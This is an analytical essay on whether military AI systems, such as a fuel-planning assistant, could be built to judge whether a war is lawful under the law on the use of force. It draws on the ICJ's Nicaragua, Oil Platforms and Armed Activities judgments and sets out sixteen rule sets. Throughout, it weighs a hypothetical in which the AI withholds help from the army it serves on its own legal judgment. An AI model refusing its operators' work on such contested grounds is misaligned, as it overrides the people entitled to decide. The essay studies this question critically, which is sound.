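# Can a deployed AI system judge whether the war it serves is lawful?

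## What the system would be asked to judge

Armed forces use AI systems to plan operations, sort intelligence and recommend targets, sometimes in wars whose legality other states dispute. A legality check is a proposed rule that would require such a system to judge whether the war it serves is lawful and to act on the result, for instance by withholding its help. The proposal concerns whether going to war is lawful, which is separate from whether soldiers fight lawfully.

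A staff officer might ask a planning assistant, a language model with access to the army's supply records, to schedule fuel for three armoured brigades that will cross a neighbour's border in nine days. The work is mostly arithmetic based on daily fuel consumption, tanker capacity and road distances. Someone reading the request line by line would find no war crime in it, since the trucks are military, the fuel is for military vehicles and no civilian is a target. But if the invasion is unlawful, the schedule would help carry out an unlawful act.

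International law has separate rules for whether a task is lawful and whether the war it serves is lawful. *Jus in bello*, also called international humanitarian law, governs how a party may use force in an armed conflict. It protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and it limits weapons. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may use force at all. A developer who trains a system to refuse help with war crimes has dealt only with *jus in bello*, so the system could still prepare a fuel schedule for an unlawful war.

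### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls this ban a peremptory norm, meaning that states cannot set it aside by agreement. The Charter has two clear exceptions to it.

One lawful ground for using force is self-defence. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that suffers an armed attack may respond with force, alone or with allies, without first asking permission. The response must be necessary and proportionate, requirements that *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) explains at length. The need for it ends once the UN Security Council has taken effective measures.

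The other exception is force that the Security Council authorises. The Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can impose measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications. If it considers these inadequate, it can authorise military action. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

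A government may invite foreign troops onto its own territory, for example to help against a rebellion. The usual reasoning is that force used on a state's territory with its consent is not force against that state. The invitation covers only the inviting state's territory, whereas a response in self-defence can, as Roscini notes, reach into the aggressor's territory. Other grounds are contested. The ICRC mentions the right of peoples to self-determination as a possible further exception, and some states and scholars have argued for humanitarian intervention.

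The same fuel schedule could therefore serve a lawful war. The neighbour may have invaded last month, and the brigades may be driving its army back. The Council may have authorised the operation, or the neighbour's government may have asked for it. The system could not distinguish these cases from conquest using the litres and distances alone. It would need to know who attacked whom, what the Council decided, and who can speak for the neighbour's government, and the request contains none of this. The ICRC also observes that in nearly all wars between states, at most one side can have a lawful ground. If both armies used planners with a perfect legality check, the check would nearly always block at least one of them.

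### Why the law keeps the two questions apart

A soldier can fight lawfully in an unlawful war. The ICRC gives reasons for this that are hard to dismiss, though many people find it perverse. Humanitarian law applies mostly after someone has already broken the ban on force, so if it lapsed in unlawful wars, it would lapse just when people needed it. The people caught up in a war are not to blame for their state's decision to start it. And states at war never agree on which of them is the aggressor, so if the rules depended on that, each side would consider itself exempt.

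In the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at Geneva, regards Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine but says that if Ukrainian troops defend every house in a village, Russian troops may attack every house without violating humanitarian law. He reports that this statement shocks Ukrainians who hear it. It does not make the invasion lawful. Sassòli writes that even killing soldiers on the battlefield may be an act of aggression, which is the gravest unlawful use of force by a state and a crime for which its leaders can be tried. In the preamble to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, the parties declare that nothing in the treaty legitimises aggression and that its protections apply whatever the origin of the conflict (reproduced in Abyssinia Law's *Jus ad Bellum vs Jus in Bello*). Humanitarian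 law also binds the defending state, which may not use a prohibited weapon even if the weapon is necessary and proportionate for its self-defence.

Some philosophers reject the separation. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, name Jeff McMahan as the leading challenger. The dispute is partly over which rights in war, if any, the unjust side keeps. *The equal application of the laws of war*, an article in the ICRC's journal, rejects unequal rules as "unsound in conception, impossible to implement effectively".

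The traditional law of naval warfare allows a belligerent to stop and search merchant ships, including neutral ones. Even Sassòli, who is strongly attached to the separation between the law on going to war and the law on how it is fought, is convinced by the argument that an aggressor forfeits this right. The United States strongly condemned Russia for stopping and searching a Turkish ship in the Black Sea, although two American military lawyers say the Russian sailors did exactly what the US Department of Defense's own manual prescribes. If that argument about aggressors is right, an AI assistant asked to plot a course for such a search would have to judge whether the war was lawful before it could tell whether its task was.

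A legality check would leave humanitarian law in force, but a carelessly designed one could do some of the harm that the separation is meant to prevent. A system that refused every request from an army it judged the aggressor would also refuse to route ambulances or check a target list for hospitals, which would put the wounded and civilians at greater risk. Any sensible version would have to exempt such work.

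The disagreement over which side is the aggressor causes more trouble. Sassòli notes that international courts rule on this only after the conflict is over, if at all. Humanitarian law avoids the problem by applying regardless of which side is in the right. A system that checks the war's legality has to judge which side is in the right while the war is going on and one of the parties is using the system.

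### Three kinds of system

Here, "refusal" means that the system does not produce the output its user wants, whether or not it gives a reason. The form refusal takes depends a good deal on the system.

A chat assistant answers requests in ordinary language. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) traces how the main American models entered military use in late 2024. Anthropic made its Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. Scale AI built Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model, for tasks including planning military operations. OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. Such an assistant could decline the fuel schedule, say why, and still answer the same officer's question about the treatment of prisoners. The refusal would only delay the army, since a competent staff can schedule fuel without the assistant.

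A decision-support system is software that informs or advises the human who makes a decision. Roscini divides these systems into descriptive ones, which organise and present data, predictive ones, which forecast, and prescriptive ones, which also recommend a course of action. Israel's Gospel, which recommends buildings for attack to a human analyst, is prescriptive, and it could withhold a recommendation. A purely descriptive system has fewer ways to refuse. Palantir's platform in Ukraine maps Russian troop movements, artillery positions and supply lines in real time, and about the only way it could refuse is by shutting off the map, which would also remove any help the map gave in keeping fire off civilians. Many of these systems don't hold conversations in which a question about the war could come up. The check would fit more naturally at deployment, where it would determine whether the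 software runs for this campaign at all.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon could refuse to fire, but it would have little information about the war, because its sensors detect the object in front of it and not recent diplomacy. Refusing could also endanger people on the ground. Roscini lists Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets, among autonomous systems with limited AI. If an interceptor held its fire because its own state was the aggressor, the rocket would hit the people below.

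Weapons, unlike most of the other systems, also raise the question of whether the system's own use of force is lawful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) opens with a scenario, borrowed from a New York Times blog, in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot registers an attack, both robots fire, and a dozen soldiers are killed or injured. There was no war for the robots to assess until they fired. A legality check on a fuel planner would assess a decision that leaders had already made, but a check on one of these robots would have to assess the robot's own shot in less than a second.

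A decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice when its operator approves whatever it recommends. Roscini takes this risk seriously because of automation bias, the human tendency to defer to a computer's output. If the operator always follows the system, the strike does not happen when the system withholds its recommendation.

### Three forms of the proposal

People who want a machine to respect the law on going to war could be asking for quite different things.

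Engineers could write the law into the system as rules. Before scheduling the fuel, the planner would check whether there has been an armed attack, whether the Security Council has authorised force, and whether the territorial government has consented. Anyone with access could read the rules and argue about them, but someone would still have to word them and fill in the answers. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, point out that necessity and proportionality are "contested and malleable concepts", and that a programmer would have to turn them into discrete yes-or-no decisions. They expect a state that reads the Charter permissively to train its system on different historical cases from a state that is reluctant to use force. Two planners built to apply the same law could therefore give opposite answers about the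 same invasion.

Another version relies on judgement. The system would either weigh the evidence as a lawyer might or defer to someone else's conclusion. If it defers to the legal advisers of the government that deploys it, it will hardly ever contradict that government, and the check adds little to what the advisers already do. If it defers to the Security Council, its answer is subject to the veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can block enforcement against itself. A system that relies on its own judgement avoids both problems, but it lets a commercial product, or whoever trained it, overrule a government on a question of war.

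In the remaining version, outsiders, perhaps inspectors from other states or an independent auditor, would verify that the system applies a check and that nobody has switched it off. They would need more access than the other versions require, but would not have to agree on whether a given war is lawful. Their approval would therefore mean little by itself, because a check that always returned "lawful" could still pass inspection. Secrecy is also an obstacle. Erskine and Miller describe the deliberations in which states would use such systems as cloistered and necessarily secretive.

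The versions can be combined. Engineers could write rules for the easy cases, send the hard ones to a named authority, and let inspectors confirm that both steps took place. Each part can still fail on its own, and evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the others do.

### What the scholarship has asked

Most of the debate on military AI concerns conduct in war, above all autonomous weapons and the software that recommends targets. Erskine and Miller find the same emphasis in diplomacy. The political declaration on military AI that 51 countries had signed by November 2023 calls for legal reviews of military AI, but its focus is international humanitarian law. The fuel planner would pass a review on those terms. The non-binding Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported after a summit in Seoul in September 2024, goes a little further. It lists logistical support among the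 activities AI may transform, warns of a lower threshold for conflict, and names the UN Charter as applicable law.

Older work on autonomous weapons and *jus ad bellum* is about whether such weapons make war more likely by making it less of a burden for the side that has them. Blanchard and Taddeo examine that objection and conclude that *jus ad bellum* principles are the wrong ones for assessing a weapon. This work does not consider whether the weapon should assess the war.

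As far as Deeks and her co-authors could tell, their 2018 article was the first research on AI in the decision to go to war. They consider algorithms that estimate whether an attack is imminent, suggest how much force would be proportionate, or answer a cyber attack faster than a human could. They find it "hard to imagine" a world in which a computer takes the final decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller similarly distinguish automated self-defence from decision support for leaders. Roscini considers whether AI could help a state keep its self-defence necessary and proportionate. He cautiously concludes that it could help gather information, but seriously doubts that the legal tests can be encoded. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, is more sceptical, and fears that such advice will push leaders towards treating war as an engineering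 exercise.

In nearly all of this work, the AI system helps a government reach its own decision. The closest thing to a legality check is a set of conditions that Roscini attaches to any system with power to use force. The system would have to demand that the attacker stop, or leave a human time to make that demand, unless it would be futile. A human would also have to be able to halt the system if the Council intervened. These conditions require the system to follow the law when it acts for the state, but they do not let it enforce the law against the state.

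The literature on advising leaders is still useful for the question of refusal, because both tasks draw on the same abilities. A system that cannot reliably tell a leader whether an armed attack has occurred cannot reliably refuse on that ground either. A leader can overrule bad advice, but a mistaken refusal takes effect unless someone has the power to override it. If the government has that power, the refusal is in effect only advice. Deeks and colleagues argue that a bare estimate of a 90 percent chance of attack is not enough for leaders to act on, and that the system should show what the figure rests on. An army whose fuel-planning system refuses to work nine days before an operation would have at least as strong a claim to an explanation.

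## Writing the law of self-defence as rules

Engineers who tried to write the law on going to war as rules would spend most of their effort on self-defence. They could look up whether the Security Council has authorised a war, but a claim of self-defence depends on what happened, who did it and what else the victim could have done. Lawyers disagree about the rule as well as the facts on most of these points.

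A program could work through the test for self-defence as a series of questions, in order, and stop as soon as one answer went against the state. Was there an armed attack, and who made it? Is it under way, or at least imminent? Would peaceful means be enough? Is the response proportionate? Has the Security Council already taken effective measures? As Roscini explains, the armed attack only triggers the right, while necessity and proportionality govern the response, so a state that has suffered an attack can still respond unlawfully.

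The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, has applied much of this test in three judgments and rejected the claim of self-defence each time. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States had mined Nicaragua's waters, attacked its ports, oil installations and a naval base, and armed and trained the contras, who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. *Oil Platforms* (2003) concerned American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf some fifteen years earlier. *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (*Armed Activities*, 2005) concerned Uganda's advance into the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), which Uganda justified as a response to rebels based there.

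### The armed attack

In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser unlawful uses. When a state sends an armed band into another country, the operation counts as an armed attack only if its "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. Otherwise it is a "mere frontier incident". The judges gave no threshold for deaths, troop numbers or territory taken, so a programmer would have to supply one.

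The United States does not accept this threshold. Roscini cites the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* for the view that a "use of force" under Article 2(4) and an "armed attack" under Article 51 are the same thing. On that view, the victim of any unlawful force may defend itself, within the limits of necessity and proportionality. The Court allows the victim of a lesser use of force only proportionate countermeasures. The judges declined to say whether these could ever include force, but they did say that other states may not use force on the victim's behalf.

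The American claim in *Nicaragua* failed at this step. Weapons had passed through Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador between July 1979 and early 1981, but the Court held that supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack, so the flow did not count as one even at its peak and even if Nicaragua's government was behind it. The Court did hold Nicaragua responsible for some raids into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984. It knew so little about the raids that it found it hard to say whether they amounted to an armed attack, singly or together, and it looked instead at how the supposed victims had behaved.

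Their behaviour mattered because a state that fights on another's behalf may not rely on its own assessment of whether that state was attacked. The victim must have declared itself attacked and asked for help. El Salvador first did both publicly in August 1984, about three years after the American operations began, and the Court saw no sign of a timely request from Honduras or Costa Rica. These conditions are among the easier ones to code, because declarations and requests usually leave a record that an ally's planner could search for. But meeting them does not prove that an attack took place, since a government can falsely declare itself a victim.

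### The attacker

States can attack through armed groups. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ treated a group's attack as the state's own if the state had sent the group or was substantially involved in what it did. The harder dispute is whether a state has a right of self-defence against a group that acts on its own. The narrow reading denies that right, while the wide reading grants it and allows the victim to pursue the group into a country whose government did not send it. The United States relied on the wide reading in 2014, when it told the Security Council that it could strike Islamic State in Syria because the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks.

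Uganda had trouble supporting its claim on this point. The DRC had allowed Ugandan troops to fight rebels near the border, but the ICJ found that this consent never covered operations deep inside the country and had ended by 8 August 1998 at the latest. President Kabila had announced the end of "the presence of all foreign military forces" that July, but his statement was mainly about Rwandan troops and the judges found its wording ambiguous. Once the consent ended, Uganda needed another justification. It never argued that the Congolese army had attacked it. Instead, it blamed the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), a rebel group, and alleged a conspiracy between the ADF, the DRC and Sudan, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005).

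The Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the ADF's attacks, directly or indirectly. Even if the attacks counted together as a series, they could not be attributed to the DRC, so the Court said it did not need to rule on whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces can justify self-defence. A programmer looking in the judgment for a rule on armed groups would find that Uganda lost and that the general question is still open.

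In *Oil Platforms* the problem was proving who had attacked. On 16 October 1987, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) recounts, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, near Kuwait's harbour. Three days later the United States destroyed two Iranian oil installations, which it said Iran used as a base for attacks on ships. On 14 April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, and four days later American forces attacked more platforms. The Court was not satisfied that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine, and it attributed the mining to "an unidentified agency" in a passage that Roscini quotes. No reading of the law on armed groups would have helped the United States, because its targets were Iranian and it had not shown that Iran was the attacker.

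### Timing

Nobody disputes that a state may respond while an attack is under way. If the attack is over and no other is expected, Roscini says, a response comes too late and is a reprisal, which the law forbids. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, however, accepted some reprisals that were meant to deter and not merely to punish. If the attack belongs to a continuing campaign, the victim may act to prevent the next one. "Under way" therefore has no obvious definition in code. Someone would have to decide how long a pause between two rocket attacks makes them separate incidents instead of parts of one campaign.

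Using force before an attack has begun is more controversial. Discussion usually starts with the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote afterwards that self-defence required a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), calls this the commonly accepted standard for striking first. Dinstein held that Article 51 excludes preventive force altogether. The legal scholar Thomas Franck thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first and perhaps decisive attack. Roscini does not settle the dispute but insists that, if the law allows such strikes at all, the expected attack must be unavoidable and so close that the victim has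 no time to try anything else.

A wider reading would let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity" before an attack. The deadline is when the victim will lose its chance to defend itself, which may be well before the attack. Deeks and colleagues report that supporters of this reading are thinking particularly of cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction, and some writers would stretch imminence further as machines get better at forecasting. Kevin Jon Heller, in a 2025 essay that Roscini cites, denies that the wider reading is the law and says it should not become the law. Leys cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, in support of Webster's formula, but Deeks and colleagues cite the next page in support of the last window.

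The ICJ expressed no view on imminent attacks in either *Nicaragua* or *Armed Activities*, because the parties had relied only on attacks that had already happened. But a document from Uganda's own High Command weakened its case in *Armed Activities*. The document, dated 11 September 1998, listed five purposes for the operation in the DRC, including denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory and being ready for "irresponsible threats of invasion". The ICJ found the purposes essentially preventive, since only one, neutralising Ugandan rebel groups that had been receiving outside help, responded to anything that had already occurred. A military planning system might well have a document of this kind among its inputs, and a statement of an operation's purpose could reveal more about its legality than data on troop movements.

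### Peaceful means

Necessity requires that no peaceful means would have stopped the attack. Roscini lists negotiation, economic sanctions, law enforcement and, against a cyber attack, defences that fall short of force. A state must have good reason to expect that these would fail, but it does not have to try them first.

Part of this would be easy to write down. The scholars Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer, whom Roscini quotes, see an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that peaceful means are inadequate while an attack is under way, so a rule could treat necessity as satisfied while the fighting continues. It would need an exception for an invader who has stopped fighting but still holds captured land, because the victim might be able to negotiate a withdrawal. Before an attack, the presumption does not apply, and the system would have to estimate what diplomacy could still achieve.

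The American claim in *Nicaragua* failed here too. The United States took its measures in December 1981, or in March at the earliest, after the rebels' main offensive against the Salvadoran government had collapsed in January. The ICJ concluded that it had been possible to remove the main danger without American operations against Nicaragua. A rule about timing could have detected this failure, given the right dates.

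In *Oil Platforms*, the judges described necessity as "strict and objective", with no room for a "measure of discretion". A state's sincere belief that it had to act is therefore not enough. The United States also had to show that the platforms were legitimate military targets, and according to Roscini the Court found its evidence insufficient. The case arose under a treaty between the two countries, so the formal finding was narrower than a ruling on self-defence. *Judgment in the case concerning Oil Platforms* (2004), a journal's summary, reports that the Court found by fourteen votes to two that the attacks were not necessary to protect essential American security interests. *The Oil Platforms Case*, an academic study of the judgment, concludes that the Court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence. Even a programmer who copied the Court's reasoning faithfully would therefore be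 writing rules based on reasoning that other lawyers reject.

### Proportionality

Proportionality limits the whole defensive response, but lawyers disagree about what to measure that response against. On the harm reading, a state compares the scale and effects of its response with those of the attack. *Oil Platforms* gives this reading some support. In April 1988, after a mine badly damaged an American ship without sinking it or killing anyone, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms as part of a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates along with other vessels and aircraft. The Court refused to judge the platform attacks in isolation and held that the operation as a whole was not a proportionate response.

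On the aim reading, the state may do what it takes to halt and repel the attack, even if this causes more harm than the attack did. Roscini prefers this reading and describes it as the mainstream view among scholars. Roberto Ago, who studied the question for the UN's International Law Commission, wrote that the objective must be to repel the attack and prevent it from succeeding, "and nothing else". Roscini mainly argues that the harm reading could leave a state without its only effective defence. He also cites the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges did not rule out their use when a state's survival was at stake.

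The two readings overlap in practice. Someone who holds the aim reading still looks at the response's duration, geographical reach, targets, weapons and damage, because a great imbalance suggests that the state has gone beyond defence. The ICJ counted distance against Uganda, remarking that seizing towns and airports many hundreds of kilometres from the border seemed neither proportionate to the cross-border raids nor necessary to stop them. Britain, by contrast, generally left the Argentine mainland alone when it retook the Falkland Islands in 1982. Roscini accepts that strikes far from the front may be proportionate against a full-scale invasion, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

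Those who share the aim reading disagree about how much it permits. Dinstein thought that a defensive war could continue until the enemy's total defeat. Judith Gardam doubts that a state could lawfully seek regime change or the destruction of the aggressor's army without the Security Council's approval, while Chris O'Meara would allow a state to overthrow a government in the rare case where nothing else would work. David Kretzmer argues that proportionality in this field just repeats the necessity test, so a programmer who agreed with him might leave out the proportionality step.

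Both readings are also hard to apply in software that handles one task, because the system needs information about the effects of the whole campaign. A fuel planner has data only on the part that needs fuel. The system would also have to repeat the assessment as the war went on, since an answer given on the opening day may be out of date by the third month. In *Nicaragua* the Court objected that the United States had carried on long after any armed attack could reasonably have been in prospect.

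### The Security Council

Roscini argues, partly from the records of the Charter's drafting, that under this limit in Article 51 only effective Council measures suspend the right of self-defence, whatever form they take. Sanctions might be enough in one war and useless in another, so a system applying his reading would have to judge whether the measures are working. The simplest rule to code would search for a Council resolution and switch the right off when one appears, but a victim would then lose the right to defend itself even if its attacker ignored the Council.

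Article 51 also obliges a state to report its defensive measures to the Council immediately. A program could check this in seconds, but the result is weak evidence of whether the use of force was lawful. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ held that a report is not a condition of lawful self-defence under customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding. The lack of a report is only evidence of whether the state believed its own claim. The judges noted that the United States had sent no report, although it had argued in the Council that a failure to report contradicts a claim of collective self-defence. Uganda did not report the events of August and early September 1998 either. The United States did report both of its attacks on the Iranian platforms, but the ICJ still rejected its claim of self-defence.

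None of the three claims failed because the Security Council had acted. A program that stopped at the first defect would have ended *Nicaragua* at the question of whether there was an armed attack, and the other two cases at the question of who the attacker was. The judges went on to comment on necessity and proportionality in all three, and without those comments there would be much less to code.

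### Sixteen versions of one law

An invented case shows how much depends on the choice of reading. An armed group in state B keeps firing rockets into state A and has killed two people. B's government did not send the group and does not help it, but cannot stop it. A's intelligence service forecasts a much larger attack in a month and expects the group to move its launchers out of reach within days. A deep invasion of B would stop the rockets and prevent the larger attack, and nothing less would do either. The invasion would cause far more death and damage than the rockets have, and more than the larger attack probably would. Talks have failed, and the Security Council has done nothing. A's army asks its planner to schedule the fuel for the invasion.

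Suppose everyone accepts these facts and the programmers have to settle only four points of law. The threshold for an armed attack is either high, as the ICJ held, or low, as the United States holds. Attacks by independent armed groups either count as armed attacks or do not. The test for imminence is either strict, as in the *Caroline* formula, or wide, as in the "last window of opportunity" test. Force must be proportionate to either the harm from the attack or the aim of the defence. Two options on each of four points make 16 possible rule sets.

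| | Groups count, aim reading | Groups count, harm reading | Groups do not count, aim reading | Groups do not count, harm reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low threshold, wide imminence** | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| **Low threshold, strict imminence** | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| **High threshold, wide imminence** | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| **High threshold, strict imminence** | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

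The invasion is lawful under three of the sixteen combinations. A has no claim if attacks by independent groups do not count, and the invasion is excessive if proportionality is measured against the harm. Otherwise, the result depends on whether A has an armed attack to respond to. With a low threshold, the rockets are an armed attack already under way, so the forecast does not matter. With a high threshold, they are frontier incidents, and A has to rely on the larger forecast attack, which qualifies only on the wide reading of imminence because it is a month off.

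Some of the four disputed points affect the answer more often than others. For any one point, the other three can be settled in eight ways. Changing the rule on armed groups alters the answer in three of those eight cases, as does changing the measure of proportionality. Changing the threshold or the rule on imminence alters it in only one, because either can make up for the other.

The readings do not have equal support, so the thirteen-to-three split does not show which answer is legally correct. An engineer who followed the ICJ on the threshold, Webster on imminence and most scholars on proportionality would get "unlawful", whichever rule they chose on armed groups. One who took the American view of the threshold, counted armed groups and measured proportionality against the aim would get "lawful" without needing the forecast. Both could cite respectable authorities for their choices,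 and neither would have made a programming mistake.

Sixteen is also a low count, because a third reading of the threshold, on which many small attacks add up to one large one, would raise it to 24. In *Armed Activities* the Court considered adding up the attacks this way but did not have to decide whether to allow it. The example also favours A, since some lawyers who measure proportionality against the aim would still object to an invasion that did so much more damage than the attacks it was meant to stop.

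### Can anyone code these concepts?

In 2018, Deeks and colleagues doubted that a programmer could turn this law into yes-or-no steps, partly because governments had already struggled to automate decisions about who receives welfare benefits and who may board a plane. They expected international law to be harder to automate, because its concepts are often more general and states agree less about what they mean. A government's approach also depends on the circumstances and can change with the next administration, so programmers with little legal training would have to keep rewriting fundamental parts of the code.

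They thought that judging whether a response is proportionate was similar in nature to the estimates of civilian harm that armed forces already make, though more complex, and that an effective solution "may only be a matter of time". They were more doubtful about predicting attacks, because a government may move troops to a border only to frighten its neighbour or test its reaction. They also noted that few events since 1945 have been internationally recognised as armed attacks, which leaves few examples for training a learning system.

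Roscini's version is broader. He thinks it unclear whether anyone can turn an idea like reasonableness into code, since the law of self-defence does not work like a speed limit. He argues that AI systems can detect objects but cannot understand the meaning of concepts or reason abstractly, a limitation known as the "semantic gap". He also questions whether an algorithm could weigh values as different as the need to repel an attack and the effects of the response. He concedes that this weighing is less of a problem on the harm reading of proportionality, which compares one quantity of harm with another. That should worry anyone who wants the law in code. Because the harm reading is easier to program, engineers would have a practical reason to adopt a view of the law that Roscini and most scholars reject.

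The claim about meaning is out of date. Roscini takes it from an August 2019 ICRC report on the technical side of human control over autonomous systems, and it fits software that labels objects in images much better than it fits current language models. A language model can work without a decision tree. It can read a prose account of the *Nicaragua* dispute, discuss whether peaceful means were reasonably available in December 1981, and revise its answer if someone changes the date of the rebels' offensive. Lawyers also apply words like "reasonable" without reducing them to yes-or-no steps. A model may still argue badly about what is reasonable, but it is no longer true that machines cannot handle the concept at all.

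The ability to work without fixed rules matters most when a situation only looks like a textbook case. Leys begins with an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days and believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and had authority to use them. Its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused consent because he did not believe the submarine was under attack, which meant that firing would not be self-defence. A rule that treated explosions close to the hull as an armed attack would have wrongly treated firing as self-defence. A language model could at least consider that the charges might be a signal, though Roscini fairly wonders whether an AI system would have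 been as cautious as Arkhipov.

A different approach is to leave the legal conclusion to people. *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2020) proposes that lawyers identify the applicable law, programmers then train an algorithm on factors relevant to it, and people interpret the predictions in light of that law. The paper is about the conduct of war, but the method could also be applied to self-defence. For example, a system could estimate how likely sanctions are to work and leave a lawyer to decide whether that makes force necessary. This avoids coding the contested terms, but it also gives up the strict form of the legality check, because the system would no longer reach a conclusion it could act on.

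The other half of the argument by Deeks and colleagues, that each state would build its own doctrine into its system, still holds. Better language skills do not settle whether attacks by independent armed groups count as grounds for self-defence. A model assessing A's invasion of B needs a standard for judging the damage, and if its instructions do not supply one, it will use whichever standard its training has made most likely. Written rules at least make that choice visible to others. A model without them might also apply different readings at different times; Roscini notes that systems with a random element can produce different outputs from the same input.

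A good lawyer who did not know which reading to apply would tell A that the invasion is lawful on some readings and unlawful on others. A language model could do the same. The fuel planner cannot give a conditional answer, because it either produces the schedule or does not. Someone has to choose a reading for it or tell it what to do when the readings conflict. If the planner refused unless the operation was lawful under every rule set, it would refuse A. If it refused only when the operation was unlawful under every rule set, it would help in A's war and many other disputed wars.

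On the facts the Court found, even that lenient version would have ruled out the three claims the Court rejected. All three fail under each of the sixteen rule sets, because each claim had a defect outside the four disputes. The United States acted against Nicaragua after the main danger had passed and before El Salvador had publicly asked for help. In the Iran case, the United States could not show that Iran had attacked its ships. Uganda seized airports that it did not need in order to stop raids across its border. A planner with the Court's findings could have refused all three operations without taking sides on the threshold, armed groups, imminence or the measure of proportionality, but the Court made those findings years after the operations began.

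## Where the correct answers would come from

Anyone building a legality check would need ground truth, a set of past wars with answers the developer treats as correct. A system that learns from examples needs it for training, and one that follows written rules needs it for testing. The three ICJ judgments are an obvious place to start, but they came late. The Court decided *Nicaragua* in June 1986, more than four years after the American operations began. It decided *Armed Activities* in December 2005, a little over seven years after Uganda lost Congo's consent. *Oil Platforms* took longest and was decided in November 2003, sixteen years after the first American attack and fifteen and a half after the second.

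The Court rejected all three claims, so a system that always answered "unlawful" would get them right. The developer would therefore need examples of lawful wars too, and many more examples of both kinds.

### Bodies that can rule on a war

The ICJ can decide a case only if both states have consented, whether in a general declaration, in a treaty or for that one dispute. Congo could sue Uganda because both had made general declarations. It also sued Rwanda, which had sent troops into Congo in the same war, but the Court dismissed that case in 2006 because Rwanda had not consented. States can also withdraw their consent. The United States withdrew its general declaration in 1985, while *Nicaragua* was pending, and in 2018 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty under which Iran had brought *Oil Platforms*. A developer therefore cannot infer from the lack of a judgment whether a war was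 lawful.

The Security Council does not need the consent of the state it judges, and it can act within days. But it has seldom used the word "aggression", and did so mostly in the 1970s and 1980s about raids by South Africa, Southern Rhodesia and Israel. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council condemned the invasion as a breach of international peace and later authorised a coalition to reverse it, but its main resolutions did not call the invasion aggression. A program that searched only for findings of aggression in those resolutions would miss one of the clearest cases on record. The same search applied to the Council's 1981 resolution on Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor would miss that case too, although the Council unanimously condemned the bombing as a clear violation of the Charter. Because of the veto, the Council has never found that a permanent member committed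 aggression. It is more useful for lawful examples, because force that it authorises is lawful within the terms it sets.

In 1974 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted Resolution 3314, which defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territory or independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter. The resolution lists examples, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. The ICJ drew on the armed bands example in *Nicaragua*. A state that breaks the Charter by using force first is presumed to be the aggressor, but the Security Council may decide otherwise in the circumstances. The Assembly meant the definition as guidance for the Council, so it gives a developer terms for describing aggression but very few answers.

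The Assembly has also condemned particular wars. In 1989 it called the American invasion of Panama "a flagrant violation of international law". The Just Security article *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* discusses this precedent. Such resolutions are recommendations, and how governments vote on them depends on alliances as well as law.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals. Under Article 8 bis of its statute, a leader commits the crime of aggression by planning or carrying out an act of aggression that "by its character, gravity and scale" is a manifest violation of the UN Charter. The states that drafted the article in 2010 agreed that none of these three components is enough alone. The ICC has had jurisdiction over the crime since July 2018, but it cannot try leaders of states outside the statute for aggression unless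 the Security Council refers the situation. This rule excludes American, Israeli and Iranian leaders, as Middle East Eye explains, and it also excludes Russian leaders.

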